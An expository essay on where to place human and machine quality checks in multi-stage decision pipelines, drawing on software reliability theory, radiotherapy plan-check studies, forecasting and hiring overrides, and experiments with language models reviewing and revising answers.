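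Software engineers have long argued that defects cost much more to fix late than early. The usual source is Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, and the advice to look for defects sooner is now called "shift left". *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines* lists several later estimates. One is that fixing a defect in testing costs 4 to 5 times as much as fixing it in design, another is 10 to 25 times for defects that reach production, and a third ranges from 1 to 100 times depending on the defect. It also cites a manufacturing rule that preventing a defect costs $1, detecting it costs $10 and correcting it after a failure costs $100, though such round figures suggest a rule of thumb more than a measurement.

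Menzies and colleagues tested whether issues take more effort to resolve when developers leave them until a later phase. In records from 171 software projects, they found no consistent or substantial increase. The projects all followed a disciplined method in which developers log their time and review their work early, so the result may not apply to less careful teams. It also concerns the effort of fixing a problem, not the harm the problem does to users after release.

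Both sides could be right about different defects. The effort needed to fix a defect may stay fairly flat while a program is in development, then jump once customers depend on it. Benefit decisions could be similar. Correcting a paragraph may take a judge's staff about as long late in drafting as early on, but reopening the case after payment means notices, appeals and perhaps debt collection. If so, an agency gains little by moving a check earlier within drafting, but a great deal by putting it before payment. It can test this by recording how long corrections take at each stage, instead of using a multiplier from software.

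### The untested case for early checks in data labeling

*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines* applies the software argument to data labeling. In its cost model, catching an error before annotation rather than after review saves the full cost of annotating and reviewing that item. This probably overstates the saving, because the item still needs a label. Unless the machine can produce a correct one on a second attempt, an annotator has to work on the item anyway, and the early catch saves only the time people would have spent finding and correcting the machine's mistake.

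The paper's error model also favors early checks. It is the product formula from the previous section, which leaves out errors that annotators or reviewers add. A check before annotation can't catch those errors, and the second half of the worked example showed how much they can matter.

The paper reports a search of three machine-learning conferences from 2022 to 2024, meant to find out whether other researchers pay attention to timing. Of the 47 papers found that described how they validated labels, only two (4 percent) stated at which stage validation took place. Both were surveys of annotation practice, and the reference list places them in a journal, not in the proceedings of the three conferences. The exact count is therefore doubtful, but hardly any of the papers reported timing, whether or not those two are included. The paper also examined six commercial and open-source labeling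 platforms, and none offered timing as a named setting.

This shows that researchers rarely report when they check labels, not that checking earlier would help. The team calls its hypothesis untested and the lack of evidence the strongest objection to its position. It proposes running the same check at all three points on the same data, with known correct labels, and comparing the share of errors caught at each, which would settle much of the question.

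The paper also discusses a study by Rädsch and colleagues, which analyzed 57,648 images and 924 annotators and found that improving the labeling instructions helped more than adding quality checks. The paper's response is that organizations will still run checks and must put them somewhere. That is true, but an agency with money for only one improvement should consider clearer instructions before paying for another reviewer.

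### Do errors multiply over ten stages?

A common argument for checking along the way is that small error rates add up. If each of ten stages is right 95 percent of the time, and the stages fail independently, only about 60 percent of decisions (0.95¹⁰) get through all ten without an error. Of 10,000 decisions, 4,013 would be wrong. Even if each stage were 99 percent accurate, 956 would be wrong, close to the 1,000 in the running example.

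Lin and Yeh make the 95 percent calculation for their ten-stage review software, then say it substantially overstates the problem. People correct some errors at decision points. Many errors don't cause others. For example, a wrongly excluded trial is missing from the later stages, but its absence doesn't make the software misread the remaining trials. The stages that calculate statistics run ordinary code, which doesn't make a language model's mistakes. The 95 percent figure is an assumption, since Lin and Yeh report no accuracy measurements.

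The calculation could also be too optimistic because it treats failures as independent, when a bad input at one stage can make failure at the next more likely. If a stage extracts figures from the wrong table, every stage that uses them will produce a wrong result, even if it makes no errors of its own.

Compounding doesn't by itself favor early checks. Suppose a check after each of the ten stages corrects 80 percent of the errors from that stage. Each stage then leaves errors in 1 percent of decisions instead of 5, and 956 of the 10,000 end up wrong. A single check at the end that corrected 80 percent of all the errors would also leave 956 wrong, but would require 10,000 examinations instead of 100,000. But the end reviewer would have to look for ten kinds of error at once, including some that later stages had hidden. Ten checks are worthwhile only if they catch more errors than one reviewer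 could at the end, or prevent enough wasted work.

Lin and Yeh's own design requires human decisions at several stages of the pipeline. A person must define the question before the search begins, settle screening disagreements and confirm the type of analysis, and later judge the quality of the evidence and interpret the results. The last stage, which scans the manuscript for exaggerated claims, requires no human decision. The person who checks the screening can restore a missing trial before the software calculates anything, but sees only the trials on which two runs of the same model disagree. If both runs exclude a trial, the person never sees it. Lin and Yeh leave open whether these human decisions make the finished reviews more or less accurate.

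## How many errors does a last check catch that the others missed?

A check's added catch is the number of errors it catches that no other check in the pipeline would have caught. You can't work this out from its solo catch rate, which is the share of errors it would catch working alone. A reviewer who would catch 60 percent of errors alone adds little if the machine already catches the same ones, but adds a lot if the machine misses them.

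In the earlier example, the machine caught 800 of 1,000 wrong decisions and the reviewer's added catch was 120, leaving 80 errors. That result assumed that the machine and the reviewer miss errors independently. Without that assumption, the added catch could be anything from 0 to 200, because the 400 errors the reviewer would miss alone might include all of the 200 that the machine misses or none of them.

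### The same catch rates can leave 35 errors or 125

Suppose that half of the 1,000 errors are easy for the machine and half are hard, and that it misses 5 percent of the easy ones and 35 percent of the hard ones. It then misses 25 easy errors and 175 hard ones, or 200 in all, as before. The table shows three reviewers who, working alone, would each catch 60 percent of all the errors.

| Reviewer's difficulties | Misses in machine's easy half | Misses in machine's hard half | Errors left by both | Added catch |
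|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the machine's | 10% | 70% | 125 | 75 |
| Unrelated to the machine's | 40% | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| Opposite to the machine's | 70% | 10% | 35 | 165 |

The machine passes 25 easy errors and 175 hard ones. The first reviewer misses 10 percent of the easy errors and 70 percent of the hard ones, so on average they miss 125 and catch 75. The third misses 70 percent of the easy errors and 10 percent of the hard ones, so on average they miss 35 and catch 165. A manager who tested each reviewer alone would rate them as equally good, but the third catches more than twice as many of the errors the machine missed. At $5 a decision, having either reviewer read everything the machine passes costs $46,000, or about $613 for each extra error caught by the first reviewer and $279 for the third.

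In a benefits office, the errors that are hard for software to catch may be easy for a judge, and vice versa. Software can compare every date in a draft with the agency's records, while a judge might read past a wrong digit. But the judge heard the claimant testify and might notice that the draft doesn't account for what they said, which the software can't detect.

### Why independent checkers miss the same errors

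The mathematics comes from software engineers trying to make programs more reliable. Several teams wrote the same program without consulting one another, and a computer ran all the versions and took a majority vote. The engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, so that a majority would rarely fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why versions of a program written by different teams are unlikely to fail independently, even if the teams never speak. Some inputs are harder to program for than others. The paper describes this variation with an intensity function, which gives the share of programmers whose version would fail on each input. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too. The failures are independent only if every input that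 occurs in use is equally hard.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods and so may find different inputs hard. In theory, the versions they write can fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then applied the same reasoning to checks. For each error *i*, let *m*ᵢ be the probability that the machine misses it and *h*ᵢ the probability that the reviewer does. The share of errors that both miss is the average of the two probabilities multiplied together:

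share both miss = average of (*m*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ) = (average *m*) × (average *h*) + covariance of *m* and *h*

The covariance is positive when the same errors tend to be hard for both the machine and the reviewer, and negative when errors that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example, independence predicts 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08. When the reviewer shares the machine's difficulties, the covariance is 0.045, which raises the result to 0.125. When their difficulties are opposite, the covariance is −0.045, which lowers it to 0.035.

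When the second check repeats the first, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. Repeating a check therefore never does better than independence predicts, and does worse whenever some errors are harder to catch than others. A second run of the machine would leave 62.5 errors on average, whereas independence predicts 40 (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2). The 62.5 figure assumes that chance affects what the machine misses, and a program that gives the same answer every time would leave all 200 errors from the first run.

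The formula assumes that for any particular error, one check missing it doesn't make the other more likely to miss it. This may not hold if the reviewer reads less carefully after learning that the machine found nothing. The formula also counts every error equally, but Littlewood and colleagues prove matching results for faults weighted by how often they make a program fail. An agency could similarly weight errors by the harm they do.

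### Two ways to check a railway program

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an experiment on railway signaling software. Psychologists recruited 88 computer science students, trained half to find faults by reading the code and half to find them by testing the program, and gave everyone two programs with eight planted faults each. After they excluded some participants, 27 readers and 36 testers remained.

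The two groups struggled with different faults. Fifteen percent of the readers missed one fault, compared with 94 percent of the testers, while 78 percent of the readers and only 19 percent of the testers missed another. The table compares the share of faults that each pair of checks would both miss with the share expected if the checks missed faults independently.

| Pair of checks | Faults left | Prediction from independence |
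|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Testers missed 48 percent of faults on average and readers missed 43 percent, yet pairing a reader with a tester worked better than pairing two readers. This held even in the first program, where faults that were hard for one group tended slightly to be hard for the other. A second check can therefore differ enough from the first to help, even if it isn't strongest where the first is weakest.

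Littlewood and colleagues also looked for a case where a tester and a reader together would miss more faults than two testers. Testers were much better than readers at finding faults that involved labels for train routes, which made up a quarter of the planted faults. If such faults made up half, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that two testers would miss 19.2 percent of faults and the mixed pair 19.4 percent. But they acknowledge that this calculation makes repeated checks look better than they are, because it treats all faults of one type as equally hard to find. If the calculation uses the miss rates for individual faults instead, two testers would miss about 23 percent and the mixed pair still about 19 percent, so the mixed pair does better in these data, although it could in principle do worse.

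### What radiotherapy checks could catch

Radiotherapy clinics check a treatment many times because a wrong dose, or a dose in the wrong place, can injure the patient. A physicist reviews the plan, a physician approves it, and the therapists who operate the machine make their own checks before and during treatment.

In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012) estimated how much such checks overlap. They drew on 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics voluntarily reported between 2007 and 2010. None harmed a patient, but 292 had high potential severity on a scale from the French nuclear safety authority. For each of these 292, and for 30 randomly chosen minor incidents, the researchers judged which of 15 common checks could have detected it.

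The physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have detected 63 percent of incidents, and every other check could have detected less than half. Seven checks combined could have detected 97 percent, and adding more checks did not increase that figure. If the physicist's review was one of the seven, the other six added 34 percentage points, or less than 6 points each on average.

Clinics commonly run a test before intensity-modulated radiotherapy, a treatment that varies the strength of the radiation across each beam, but this test added little to the other checks. It typically measures whether the machine delivers the planned dose, so a plan aimed at the wrong place could pass.

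The results also suggest that some errors were hard for nearly every check to catch. On average, 4.0 of the 15 checks could have detected a serious incident, so the average check could detect about 27 percent of them. If the checks had failed independently, at most about 1 percent of incidents would have escaped all 15, but about 3 percent did. Minor incidents were harder to catch than serious ones, with an average of only 2.6 checks able to detect them.

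These percentages measure what a check could have caught, not what it did catch. A physicist could detect a wrong prescription by comparing two documents, but might skip the comparison or overlook the difference. The incidents also came from staff reports, so errors that nobody noticed are missing from the data. Later papers sometimes lose the distinction between possible and actual detection. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, cite the study as showing that the combined checks actually detected 97 percent of errors before they affected patients. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* is more cautious and treats a figure of 60 percent for the physicist's check as assuming perfect performance.

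### What the checks did catch

*The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors* (Gopan, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) compared what a physicist's review could catch with what it did catch, using 356 potentially severe or critical near misses that arose before the review at one institution. The review caught or could have caught 180 of them, or 51 percent. Of these, 125 went through the review, and physicists caught 47, or 38 percent. That rate excludes errors the review could not have detected, so the review probably caught a smaller share of all the errors that reached it.

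Gopan and colleagues also estimated that software could detect 29 percent of the events by automating some of the physicist's checks. It might also catch errors that physicists currently overlook. Once the software is running, though, a physicist who repeats its checks will catch fewer additional errors than one who spends that time on checks the software can't do.

In later data from another institution, a check's catch rate varied widely with the type of error. Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes*, reviewed 1,599 incidents reported between 2019 and 2021. For each common type of error, a committee had named the earliest check that was likely to catch it. The physicists' final plan check caught 14 of 16 plans for the wrong side of the body but only 10 of 32 with incorrect settings for the radiation fields. An earlier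 physics review caught 7 of 22 suboptimal plans. Therapists, checking shortly before treatment, caught many of the errors that both reviews missed. Riegel and colleagues don't explain why, but therapists see the patient and the machine as well as the plan.

National figures can't show whether these rates are typical. Clarity PSO's *ROILS Q3 2016 Report* (2017) attributes 25 percent of discoveries in a US incident database to reviews such as the physicist's plan check. That figure is a share of the errors found, and it depends on how many errors earlier checks had removed.

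Planted errors avoid some of these problems because researchers know how many there are. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, slipped faulty plans into weekly meetings where physicians review one another's cases. The physicians detected 55 percent of the plans with clinically significant problems. In Nealon and colleagues' test, eight physicists found 27 of 40 planted errors (68 percent) with their usual method and 35 of 40 (88 percent) with a checklist, though they used the checklist second and may have improved with practice. Half of the plans contained an error, which may have made the physicists look harder than they would in a clinic.

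The checklist helped most with errors that the physicists often missed without it. It raised the share who noticed that the dose was set too high or too low from a quarter to three quarters. Helping a reviewer catch such errors is worth more than the overall average suggests, because similar colleagues are likely to miss them too.

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) gave five physicists 20 plans that software had produced from a user's entries, some of which were deliberately wrong. The physicists caught 80 percent of the wrong prescriptions and flagged no correct ones. Two physicists never commented on the safety margin around the treatment target, and missed all four wrong margins. The other three caught all four, but also flagged between 37 and 87 percent of the correct plans.

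The average catch rate for margins was therefore 60 percent, although no individual physicist had that rate. A clinic whose two reviewers both don't check margins would catch none of these errors. Replacing one of them with a physicist who does check would catch the errors but also raise many false alarms. Margins are hard to measure on the finished plan, so Court and colleagues suggest preventing the error earlier, by setting default margins and alerting users when they change one.

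### Does a fresh session make a language model a different reviewer?

Companies that use language models to write code or documents often ask the same model to check the result. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether the review is affected by the model still seeing the conversation in which it wrote the work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them three times under each of several conditions.

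| Review | What the model could see | Catch rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First review, same session | Full conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Second review, same session | Full conversation and first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Review in a fresh session | Finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

On F1, which combines the catch rate with precision, the fresh-session review scored significantly higher than the second review in the same session, but not significantly higher than a single review in the same session. An earlier version of the paper claimed an advantage over the single review too, but Song withdrew the claim after finding that it came from one run and that the records of another run could not be verified. The table leaves out the unverified run.

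The fresh session's advantage over the repeat review is also uncertain. The fresh session scored far higher in the first run (37.2 against 18.7 percent) but about the same in the third (23.7 against 23.9). The model reviewed in English in the fresh sessions and in Korean in the others, so language may account for part of the difference. Song also didn't track which errors each review found, so the experiment doesn't measure how many errors the fresh session caught that the first review had missed. A fresh session could score higher and still find mostly the same errors as the first review.

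There is some reason to expect that overlap. In every condition, the model caught 40 to 50 percent of factual errors but at most 20 percent of omissions, passages readers might misunderstand, or problems with how the work would function in its setting. A fresh session removes the earlier conversation but doesn't change what the model knows or tends to overlook. Removing it may still help if the conversation itself causes misses. Song cites Tsui's research on 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in someone else's.

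Song's own draft is a small example of how a different task can expose different errors. A fresh session found 15 errors in it. Another session, instructed to concentrate on the references, which the earlier session had not questioned, then found ten more, including seven entries with incorrect author names.

### When does a weaker reviewer beat a stronger one?

A weaker reviewer is the better choice when they catch enough of the errors that earlier checks usually miss. In the worked example, the machine misses 25 easy errors and 175 hard ones. A second check that misses a share *a* of the easy errors and a share *b* of the hard ones leaves 25*a* + 175*b* errors, so its miss rate on hard errors matters seven times as much as its miss rate on easy ones.

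A second run of the machine leaves 62.5 errors. The reviewer with opposite difficulties leaves only 35, despite catching 60 percent of errors alone compared with the machine's 80 percent. The reviewer with unrelated difficulties leaves 80, so having different difficulties doesn't always make up for being weaker. A specialist who missed every easy error and caught 80 percent of the hard ones would catch only 40 percent alone, but would leave 60 errors, fewer than the second run of the machine.

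Experiments that combine answers from people and machines suggest that the two often differ enough in what they find hard for it to matter. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and image-recognition programs label the same blurred or distorted pictures. The estimated correlation between two labelers' underlying confidence was about 0.4 for a person and a program, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs.

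Suppose the correlation is 0.4 between a person and a program and 0.7 between two programs, and every labeler's judgments are equally noisy. By their formula, the person is then a better partner for a program than a second, equally good program if the person is at least about four fifths as good at separating right labels from wrong ones. Below that, the person's different errors don't make up for the lack of skill. Likewise, pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest program, did not always beat pairing two people.

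Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found a similar benefit on a task where language models were slightly better than experts. Participants had to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a version with altered results. Adding a person to any team of models improved its accuracy, and a model did better with a human partner than with a second model. The researchers combined each team's answers by giving more weight to confident ones. When they ignored confidence, teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one. A pipeline that records only whether the reviewer approved a decision might therefore lose the benefit.

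Both experiments used a formula to merge separate answers, but a final reviewer usually decides alone, so a real pipeline may gain less. The experiments also used older machines. Yáñez and colleagues chose Llama 2 models that were not the best available because a much stronger partner can leave a person with little to add. If the machine in the example caught 98 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, even a perfect reviewer could catch only 20 more. Finding them would still mean reading about 9,000 decisions, at roughly $2,250 per error caught. That would be worth paying to prevent a wrong disability award, but not a mistake that costs $100 to fix.

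## When does a final reviewer introduce more errors than they remove?

A final reviewer who can rewrite decisions introduces more errors than they remove when nearly all the decisions that reach them are already right. As the earlier stages improve, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more right decisions to spoil. For example, they might misread a claimant's date of birth and change a correct draft to match the misreading.

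### The break-even error rate

Suppose a share *e* of the decisions reaching an editing stage is wrong. The stage repairs a share *r* of the wrong decisions and damages a share *h* of the right ones. The error rate afterward is the errors it failed to repair plus the errors it created:

error rate afterward = *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

The stage removes *er* and adds (1 − *e*)*h*, so it helps only if *er* is the larger of the two. Rearranging that condition gives the break-even error rate, below which the stage does more damage than repair:

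break-even error rate = *h* / (*r* + *h*)

In this version of the running example, the human reviewer corrects 60 percent of wrong decisions and overturns 1 percent of right ones. The break-even error rate is therefore 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6 percent.

| Wrong decisions among 10,000 | Repaired | Damaged | Wrong afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 490 |
| 164 | 98 | 98 | 164 |
| 100 | 60 | 99 | 139 |

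The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but they more than halve the errors in a poor set of drafts and add 39 errors to a good one. If they kept rereading the same drafts at the same rates, the number of wrong decisions would settle at about 164, because each further pass would then introduce as many errors as it removed.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) applies the same calculation to language models that revise their own answers, and adds a weight for the errors they introduce. If changing a right decision to a wrong one is λ times as bad as leaving a wrong one in place, the break-even rate becomes λ*h*/(*r* + λ*h*). If most of the errors a reviewer introduces are wrongful denials, and an agency considers these three times as bad as the errors the reviewer corrects, the break-even rate rises from 1.6 to 4.8 percent.

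### Which editor should go last?

Now suppose the machine can edit too. It repairs 80 percent of wrong decisions and damages 2 percent of right ones. Both rates are higher than the person's.

If the machine goes first, it leaves 200 of the 1,000 original errors and creates 180 new ones, so the reviewer receives 380 wrong decisions and 9,620 right ones. The reviewer corrects 228 of the wrong ones but makes 96 of the right ones wrong, which leaves about 248 errors. If the reviewer goes first, they pass on 490 wrong decisions, and about 288 errors remain after the machine's review.

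| | Human last | Machine last |
|---|---|---|
| Original errors that neither stage repaired | 80 | 80 |
| First stage's damage that the last stage didn't repair | 72 | 18 |
| Last stage's own damage | 96 | 190 |
| Remaining errors | 248 | 288 |

For checks that only flag items, the order made no difference to the errors that got through, and the 80 original errors here are also the same in both orders. The difference comes from the errors that the stages introduce, because the last stage can correct those added by the first, but no one reviews the work of the last stage to correct its own.

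The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Stage A turns an error rate *e* into *h*(A) + [1 − *r*(A) − *h*(A)]*e*, and stage B does the same with its own rates. Putting one expression inside the other gives the result for each order. The terms that contain *e* are identical in both and cancel, which leaves:

(error rate of A then B) − (error rate of B then A) = *r*(A)*h*(B) − *r*(B)*h*(A)

A should therefore go first when *h*(B)/*r*(B) is smaller than *h*(A)/*r*(A), so the stage with the lower ratio of damage to repair should go last. The person's ratio is 0.01/0.60, or 0.017, and the machine's is 0.02/0.80, or 0.025, so the person goes last. The rule also puts the stage with the lowest break-even error rate last, where the work is cleanest. The number of errors at the start doesn't affect the choice.

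This result comes from simple algebra under fixed rates and is not a published law. It assumes that each stage repairs and damages decisions at the same rates in either position, which may not be true of people. The person may also tend to miss the errors that the machine leaves. In the example, where 380 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, the reviewer still does more good than harm if they repair at least a quarter of those errors.

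If the machine is good enough, putting the human reviewer last can be worse than leaving them out. Suppose a new machine corrects 95 percent of wrong decisions and makes only 0.5 percent of right ones wrong. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a ratio of about 0.005, which is lower than the human reviewer's, so the machine should now go last.

| Pipeline | Remaining errors |
|---|---|
| Human alone | 490 |
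| New machine alone | 95 |
| New machine, then human | 137 |
| Human, then new machine | 72 |

Placed at the end of the pipeline, the reviewer adds 42 errors to the machine's output. A manager who compared this pipeline with the reviewer working alone would miss the problem and call it a success, because errors fall from 490 to 137. The same reviewer is useful at the front, where later stages repair most of the errors they introduce, though no person would then see the decision in its final form.

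### Sales forecasters who adjust the software

Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product, and planners then raise, lower or accept the forecast. Because a forecast is almost never exactly right, an adjustment counts as a repair if it moves the forecast closer to actual sales and as damage if it moves the forecast further away.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. In three of the companies, judgmental adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it.

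An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the average error before and after adjustment, as a percentage of actual sales. Three of the four companies were manufacturers and the other was a retailer.

| Adjustment | Error before | Error after | Moved in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
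| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

The manufacturers' raised forecasts did badly largely because the worst ones were so far off. About a third moved in the right direction but not far enough, which reduced the error by 16 percentage points on average. Another third moved in the wrong direction, which increased it by 44 points. The median error, which extreme misses barely affect, fell from 20.2 to 17.6 percent. An organization that only counts how often its reviewers help could therefore miss that their mistakes are larger than their corrections.

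The retailer's figures probably exaggerate the damage from adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that its planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage rather than how much the shops would sell, though they called both numbers forecasts. An adjustment that made the sales forecast less accurate may have been correct as an estimate of the stock needed.

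Fildes and Goodwin suggest that small adjustments do worse because planners need nerve to make a large change, and so make one only when they have good information. Some small changes seem to serve mainly to show that the planner is still doing the job. Consistent with this explanation, when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they were right about the direction 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for smaller increases. SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020) reports a similar pattern from a later case study by Fildes and Goodwin. Only 51.3 percent of the adjustments that planners based on market information improved accuracy, and fewer than 45 percent of the smallest ones did.

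Planners also chose which forecasts to change. At the manufacturers, the software's median error was 13.6 percent on the forecasts that planners left alone and more than 20 percent on those they adjusted. (The mean error, which a few extreme misses dominate, was higher on the forecasts they left alone.) Choosing the weaker forecasts makes sense given the break-even rate, because the editor has more errors to fix and fewer good forecasts to spoil. But the planners at the food company were barely selective, since they adjusted about nine forecasts in ten.

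### Hiring managers who overrule a test

Managers who most often overruled a computerized hiring test got the worst results in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018). The paper studied 15 firms that introduced the test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test scored each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could use the score or overrule it. The paper measured success mainly by how long new workers stayed. This mattered to the firms because the typical worker spent the first several weeks in paid training and left after 99 days.

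The working paper (2015, revised 2017) estimates that workers stayed about 25 percent longer once a location had the test. It also counts exceptions, such as when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool was not hired. On average, managers made 22 percent of the possible exceptions. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6 percent less time.

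A manager might have good reasons for an exception that don't appear in the data. Hoffman and colleagues tested this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed about 14 percent longer than the red one, and yellows about 12 percent longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow applicant stayed about 4 percent longer, a difference small enough to be chance. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but data from the firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign of this.

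These results don't show that managers should never overrule the test. The data include hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which every green applicant turned the job down. The study also compares managers who made more exceptions with managers who made fewer, so some individual exceptions may well have corrected the test's mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's judgment could be worth more in jobs that are more complex or involve teamwork.

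### When people overrule the machine correctly

Staff at a child maltreatment hotline did better. They use a score that estimates the risk to the child to help decide which calls the agency should investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score it displayed was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

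Staff's access to other records helps to explain this. The tool had miscalculated some of its inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), staff could see the correct history in the agency's own data systems and take it into account. A reviewer who received only the score would probably not have noticed the error.

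The hiring managers had extra information too, from resumes and interviews, and still overruled the test badly. The kind of information may matter, since hotline staff can compare a family's recorded history with the score, while an interview leaves an impression that can itself be wrong. The hotline finding shows that staff tended to overrule the tool in the right places, but the net effect on errors also depends on how often they overruled correct scores.

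### What happens when language models review answers

Experiments with language models offer an analogy, though they don't prove anything about how a judge or a sales planner behaves. Researchers can give many reviewers the same answers and count every error they fix and every error they introduce, which an office can rarely do.

Zhang had 29 openly available models answer questions on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal reasoning, then reconsider their answers without new information. Reconsidering lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases in reading comprehension, 10 of 28 in mathematics and 9 of 26 in causal reasoning. The counts for three of these cases illustrate the break-even rate.

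| Model and test | Wrong at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even rate | Repaired / damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 82.6% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 381 / 44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 10.7% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 13.5% | 122 / 159 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 14.2% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 96 / 40 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their errors. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate but still gained 25.5 percentage points, because most of its first answers were wrong. The larger one ended with more errors than it started with because it had few to repair. Olmo repaired a smaller share than either and still improved, because it rarely changed a right answer. These counts illustrate the formula but can't test it, since the net change follows from them by definition. Zhang also warns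 that many of the results lack complete records, and the tests leave out the leading commercial models.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested different reviewers on the same set of initial answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted each solution or rejected it with a critique, and Flash-Lite revised each rejected solution once.

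| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Damaged | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The model reviewing its own work had by far the highest catch rate but repaired fewer answers than gpt-oss-20b, which belongs to a different family of models. It also rejected a third of the correct answers. That did little damage only because the revising model returned the same answer in 15 of those 18 cases and a wrong one in the other three. If it had replaced all 18 with wrong answers, the final score would have been 43, lower than with no review.

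A low damage rate can therefore mean that the reviewer is careful or that nobody acts on the reviewer's requests. The distinction matters in an office where a junior decision writer is less free to ignore a judge. The experiment is a small pilot, and the gap between 64 and 58 could be chance. Also, 16 percent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which may have made it look more restrained than it was.

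### Does review beat the better reviewer working alone?

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, argue that when a reviewer could have done the whole job, its results should be compared with what it would have produced alone, rather than with the draft, the usual baseline. When the model Qwen3-8B reviewed mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose by 33.2 percentage points. Qwen3-8B scored another 6.4 points higher when it answered the questions without seeing Llama's work.

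In tests of 48 pairs of openly available models, each model reviewed the other's answers, giving 96 combinations. The reviewer read the question and the full answer and then wrote the final answer, so it could change the answer as an editor would. Only nine combinations beat the stronger of the two models working alone.

| | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that beat the stronger model alone | 1 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
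| Average change from the stronger model alone | −3.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Final answer right when only the first model was right alone | 76% | 85% |
| Final answer right when only the reviewer was right alone | 40% | 17% |

Zhang and Shrestha attribute the poor results to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. In one example, a model had to count the numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. Working alone, Qwen3-8B listed the primes up to 31 and correctly answered 11. As a reviewer, it again found the correct limit of 31 but copied the first model's list, which stopped at 29, and answered 10. Reviewers shown their own earlier answer instead of another model's kept more than 90 percent of the right answers they might otherwise have lost, so the second pass itself wasn't the main problem. Telling the reviewer to commit to its own answer first,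 with the other answer already in view, didn't help.

The results for weaker reviewers fit the ordering rule. When the two models were close in ability, helpful and harmful reviewers differed mainly in how often they kept the first model's right answers. The helpful reviewers kept 92 percent of the answers that only the first model had got right, while the harmful ones kept 72 percent. The two groups adopted their own right answers at similar rates, 23 and 25 percent respectively.

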